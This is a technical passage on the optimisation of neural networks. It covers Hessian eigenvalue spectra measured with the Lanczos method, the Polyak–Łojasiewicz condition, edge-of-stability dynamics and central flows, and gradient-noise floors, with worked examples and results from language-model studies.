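This takes two gradient evaluations. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) analyses the choice of ε. Higher derivatives distort the result if ε is too large, and rounding errors distort it if ε is too small. On a language model with 160 million parameters, large eigenvalues were separated from the rest of the spectrum for ε between 10^-4 and 10^-3. At 10^-5 and 10^-2, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

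The Lanczos algorithm estimates the spectrum of H from such products. It starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies by H, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After m steps it has reduced H to an m × m matrix. Each eigenvalue of that matrix represents a group of eigenvalues of H, with a weight that estimates the group's size. The algorithm finds the largest eigenvalues first. As a rule of thumb, m steps resolve eigenvalues down to λ_max/m².

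Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, which produces spurious copies of eigenvalues. Storing every vector and correcting them to stay perpendicular prevents this, but the vectors from 1,200 steps on a model with 150 million parameters take up about 750 gigabytes. Measurements on the largest models therefore stop after about ten steps, which resolve only the top two orders of magnitude of the eigenvalues. *HessFormer* (2025) reached this limit on a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters.

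Granziol and Juarev also used ten steps on OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and found very large negative eigenvalues. They call the plot only indicative because they do not know what data OpenAI trained the model on and had to evaluate the loss on other text.

### Outliers, a long tail and some negative values

Early measurements used models small enough to compute the Hessian's eigenvalues exactly. In 2016 and 2017, Levent Sagun and colleagues found that most eigenvalues lie in a bulk near zero, with a few large outliers and some negative ones much smaller in magnitude than the outliers. In 2019, Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues used the Lanczos method to estimate the eigenvalue distribution for larger image classifiers. The number of outliers in such classifiers is roughly the number of classes.

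Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tracked a transformer as it trained on 3 billion tokens of web text, and ran the 1,200 steps described above. Predicting the next token is classification with one class per vocabulary entry, here 8,192. At batch sizes 1 and 64, the spectrum has a head of about that many large eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors lie mostly in the layer that turns the model's internal state into token scores.

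In the tail that follows the head, the i-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to i^(−α). The exponent α is about 0.65 for the full Hessian and about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that remains when the model is linearised. The Gauss–Newton tail has nearly the same shape at all three batch sizes tested, and with or without the Adam optimiser's per-parameter rescaling.

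PL with constant μ requires a gap in the spectrum between 0 and μ near a minimiser, but the measured spectrum has no visible gap over six orders of magnitude. If such a checkpoint were close to a minimiser, μ could be at most about a millionth of the largest eigenvalue.

The negative eigenvalues suggest that the checkpoints are not that close to a minimum, but measurements of their size differ. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints of language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. After the warm-up phase, the most negative eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as the positive ones at batch size 64, and considerably larger at 1,024. They suspect that neurons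 that almost never activate are the cause. Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its gradient, which is nearly zero for such neurons, so the rescaling magnifies any curvature there.

Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, because Meterez and colleagues averaged over 10 million tokens and found that using 100 million did not change the spectrum significantly. The Hessian of a small batch exaggerates negative curvature on average, and Cai and colleagues designed their estimator to avoid this. The training set-ups also differ. For example, only Cai and colleagues used weight decay.

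### Why a long tail hides the exponential

Take a quadratic with 10,000 directions and eigenvalues λ_i = i^(−2), and start the flow at distance 1 from the minimum along each of them. The loss is

f(t) = ½ Σ i^(−2)·e^(−2t/i²)

By time t, the flow has nearly converged along the directions where i is well below √t and has barely moved along those where i is well above it. Replacing the sum with an integral gives f(t) ≈ 0.313/√t when t is large but well below 10^8, the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue. The loss begins to fall exponentially, like e^(−2t/10^8), only around t = 10^8.

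| t | Loss | Loss that PL guarantees | PL ratio ½‖∇f‖²/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.82 | 2.5 × 10^-3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0031 | 0.82 | 2.5 × 10^-5 |
| 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^-4 | 0.81 | 3.0 × 10^-7 |
| 10^8 | 1.4 × 10^-6 | 0.11 | 1.4 × 10^-8 |

The function is strongly convex, so the theorems about linear convergence apply to it, but their guarantee is useless for most of the run. The PL bound ensures only that the loss halves by t ≈ 35 million, whereas the loss actually halves by t ≈ 0.65. Someone who plotted the loss up to t = 10^6 would conclude that convergence is sublinear.

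More generally, suppose that λ_i is proportional to i^(−α) and that direction i holds a share of the initial loss proportional to i^(−β), with β > 1. The loss then falls like t^(−(β−1)/α) until the smallest eigenvalue sets the rate, which never happens with infinitely many directions. Velikanov and Yarotsky proved in 2021 that the population loss of very wide networks in the lazy regime follows such power laws, with an exponent that depends on the dimension of the data, the smoothness of the activation function and the kind of target function.

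Language models fit this account only in part. Meterez and colleagues estimated β by running the Lanczos algorithm from the gradient instead of a random vector. β was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the Hessian, in the part of the tail they could resolve. With β below 1, most of the remaining loss lies in the flattest directions, and the theory predicts no power law from the spectrum. It predicts instead that the loss the flow can still remove stays almost constant until a time of order p^α, where p is the number of parameters, and then decays exponentially.

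With α = 0.96 and the model's 168 million parameters (including the embeddings), p^α is roughly 80 million, in units of the inverse of the largest eigenvalue. This assumes that the tail's power law describes the whole spectrum. At batch size 1,024 the run has about 2,900 steps, and a stable step covers at most 2 of these units. The run would have to be more than ten thousand times longer to show the exponential phase.

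The measured loss curves do follow a power law, but for a different reason. Meterez and colleagues fitted 2.502 + A/T^γ to the loss of their well-tuned runs, where T is training time, and found γ ≈ 1 for nearly all of them. Averaging the parameters over time removes the effect of noisy gradients at this same rate. A power-law loss curve alone is therefore weak evidence for a power-law spectrum.

All of this treats the loss as quadratic, an assumption they also tested. They took a checkpoint, replaced the loss with its local quadratic model, and continued training on that. They built the model from the Gauss–Newton matrix so that it had no negative curvature. At batch size 64, a quadratic model started halfway through training mispredicted the fall in the true loss almost immediately. One started 80 per cent of the way through stayed within 10 per cent of the true decrease for another 5.2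 per cent of the training budget, and one started at 90 per cent did so for 8.4 per cent. These runs lowered the learning rate towards the end. With a constant learning rate, the agreement was poor.

### Sharpness rises until gradient descent leaves the flow

The curvature also changes during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise, and tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The sharpness kept rising while it was below 2/η, the threshold above which gradient descent diverges on a quadratic. They call this progressive sharpening.

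One experiment trained a network with two hidden layers of width 200 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200, which is 2/η. The parameters then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. On a quadratic the parameters would have kept diverging, but here the sharpness stayed near or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated from step to step while falling over long periods. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in a further run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and levelled off once it reached the new threshold.

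A numerical approximation of gradient flow for a standard VGG image classifier, trained on all of CIFAR-10, reached 99 per cent accuracy at t = 14.91. The sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To keep the sharpness below 2/η throughout, gradient descent would need a step size η below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to reach the same accuracy. With η = 0.16 it needed 329 steps.

Those 329 steps add up to about 53 units of time, three and a half times as long as the flow took. Large steps therefore needed less computation but more of the flow's time, because they followed a different path. The sharpness threshold for η = 0.16 is 12.5, so gradient descent had to leave the flow's path long before the sharpness neared its peak. Because gradient descent ended at a different point, the convergence rate at the flow's endpoint does not apply to it.

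Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider and shallower networks and on easier tasks. The effect of width fits the kernel theory, in which very wide networks barely change. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops late in training, as the curvature of that loss shrinks with its value. For a transformer and a deep linear network, gradient descent strayed from gradient flow even before the sharpness reached the threshold. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness grows only if it starts below the level at which it settles and the effective learning rate lets it grow.

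### How oscillation lowers the curvature

The two-weight network with target 1 and error r = ab − 1 shows why gradient descent need not diverge. Gradient flow conserves a² − b², but each step of gradient descent multiplies this quantity by exactly 1 − η²r². Gradient flow from the current weights would reach a solution with sharpness √((a² − b²)² + 4), so when η|r| is small, each gradient descent step with a nonzero error moves towards flatter solutions.

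Gradient descent starts at (2, 0.51) with η = 0.5. Gradient flow from this point would reach a solution with sharpness 4.24, above the threshold of 4. Gradient descent is unstable there, so the error changes sign at every step and grows from 0.02 to about 0.2 after 25 steps, which raises the loss a hundredfold. By then a² − b² has dropped from 3.74 to 3.48. Nearby solutions are now flat enough for the oscillation to die down, and the weights converge to a solution with sharpness about 3.76.

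The same thing happens in general. Let x̄ be the point around which gradient descent oscillates, S the sharpness there and u its eigenvector. At x̄ + zu the gradient is approximately

∇f(x̄) + zSu + ½z²∇S(x̄)

Over many oscillations z averages to zero, but z² averages to some positive σ². The averaged motion is therefore

dx̄/dt = −∇f − ½σ²∇S

and the extra term pushes towards lower sharpness. In a network, progressive sharpening pushes the other way, and the two balance with S at 2/η. That balance determines σ², and substituting it gives

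dx̄/dt = −(∇f − (⟨∇f, ∇S⟩/‖∇S‖²)∇S)

This is gradient flow without the part of its motion that would raise the sharpness. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into equations for the averaged paths, or central flows, of gradient descent and of adaptive methods such as RMSProp.

Central flows also change the energy identity. If φ is the angle between ∇f and ∇S, the loss along the central flow falls at the rate ‖∇f‖²sin²φ instead of ‖∇f‖². This loss still never rises, and the fluctuations in the measured loss come from the oscillation around the central flow. But PL with constant μ now guarantees only the exponent 2μ·sin²φ, so it doesn't guarantee exponential decay if the two gradients can become parallel. The formula covers a single eigenvalue at the threshold, and real runs often have several there.

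Cohen, Damian and colleagues derive the equations for their central flows informally and rely on experiments to support them. The central flows predicted the smoothed loss curves of gradient descent and RMSProp over long runs on several practical architectures. An earlier correction to gradient flow, a penalty on the squared gradient norm, failed at the edge of stability. The experiments train small networks on the full dataset at every step, and the predictions are less accurate at large learning rates and with cross-entropy loss.

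### Language models near the edge

People train language models on small batches with Adam, so the threshold 2/λ_max does not apply. Cai and colleagues test stability by simulation. At a checkpoint, they replace each batch's loss with its quadratic approximation, add just enough positive curvature to cancel the negative eigenvalues, and continue training with various learning rates. In one example, the simulation stays bounded at the actual learning rate and diverges at 1.2 times that rate.

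Most checkpoints were close to the edge in this sense, except in runs with small batch sizes and in periods after the learning rate had dropped. After a large enough drop, the run did not return to the edge. Learning rates far above the best setting put training well beyond the edge. At a peak rate of 0.04, the simulations predicted a critical rate about a tenth as large, and the final loss was worse.

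Meterez and colleagues dispute the exception for small batches. They point out that the simulations run for at most 50 steps, which is very little data when the batch is small. Their own simulations ran for up to 10 per cent of the training tokens and varied the learning rate and the batch size together. At batch sizes 1 and 64, stability depended on the ratio of the two, which indicates that noise causes the instability. At batch size 1,024, it depended on the learning rate alone, as in full-batch training. In every case, halving the learning rate restored stability.

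### What noise does to the PL rate

With a constant step η, the PL bound for stochastic gradient descent levels off at a floor of ηLσ²/(2μ), where σ² is again the variance of the gradient estimates. The parabola ½λx² shows where this floor comes from. Each step shrinks x by the factor 1 − ηλ and adds fresh noise of variance η²σ². The two effects balance at an expected loss of

ησ²/(2(2 − ηλ))

or about ησ²/4 for small steps. On a quadratic with many directions the same calculation applies to each one, so for small steps the floor is about η/4 times the total variance, whatever the curvatures are. The general bound is larger by a factor of about 2κ, so a small μ need not mean a high floor.

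Lowering the floor to an accuracy ε requires a step size η proportional to ε, so the number of steps grows like (1/ε)·log(1/ε), compared with log(1/ε) for exact gradients. For a fixed η, convergence is linear down to the corresponding floor, but convergence to the minimum itself is sublinear.

Interpolation removes the error floor of stochastic gradient descent, as it does for wide networks. Karimi and colleagues credit Vaswani and colleagues with proving in 2019 that the linear rate then still holds under PL. The step size still has a limit, which can be lower than the limit for full gradient descent.

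Meterez and colleagues give an example with two training examples whose losses are ½x² and (3/2)x². The average loss has curvature 2, so full-batch gradient descent is stable for η below 1. If each step uses one randomly chosen example, the step multiplies the average of x² by 1 − 4η + 5η², which is less than 1 only for η < 0.8. At η = 1, a step multiplies x by either 0 or −2. Almost every run soon lands exactly on the minimum, but the average of x² doubles at every step because of the rare runs that do not.

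Language models that see each token about once do not interpolate their training data, so the gradient noise persists and practitioners lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Both teams found that lowering it also moves training away from the edge of stability, and Meterez and colleagues saw the curvature start to grow again when this happened.

### Measurements of the PL ratio

Few studies measure ½‖∇f‖²/(f − f*) along a training run. Aich and colleagues' results for small image classifiers differ from Islamov and colleagues' results for a recurrent network by more than seven orders of magnitude, and the set-ups differ too much to say why. There is no good evidence about this ratio in large language models. Studies of their Hessians measure curvature and stability, which do not determine the ratio.

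One obstacle to measuring the Polyak–Łojasiewicz ratio, ‖∇f‖²/(f − f*), is that the minimum loss f* is unknown. For a language model with a loss of 2.6, setting f* to the fitted limit of 2.502 gives a ratio about 27 times as large as setting it to zero. Using the final loss of the same run is worse, because the gap then shrinks to zero at the end even if the gradient does not, and the ratio grows without limit. A lower bound on the true minimum gives an underestimate of the ratio, but nobody knows a tight lower bound for text.

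The spectra allow a rough estimate of the PL ratio, which on a quadratic is the average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the remaining loss lies in each direction. If the Gauss–Newton exponents α = 0.96 and β = 0.15 held for all 168 million directions, the ratio would be about 7 × 10^-7 times the largest eigenvalue. At the largest stable step size, the gap to the quadratic model's minimum would then take about 340,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e, over a hundred times the length of the run at batch size 1,024. This estimate depends mostly on the flattest directions, which the Lanczos algorithm cannot resolve.
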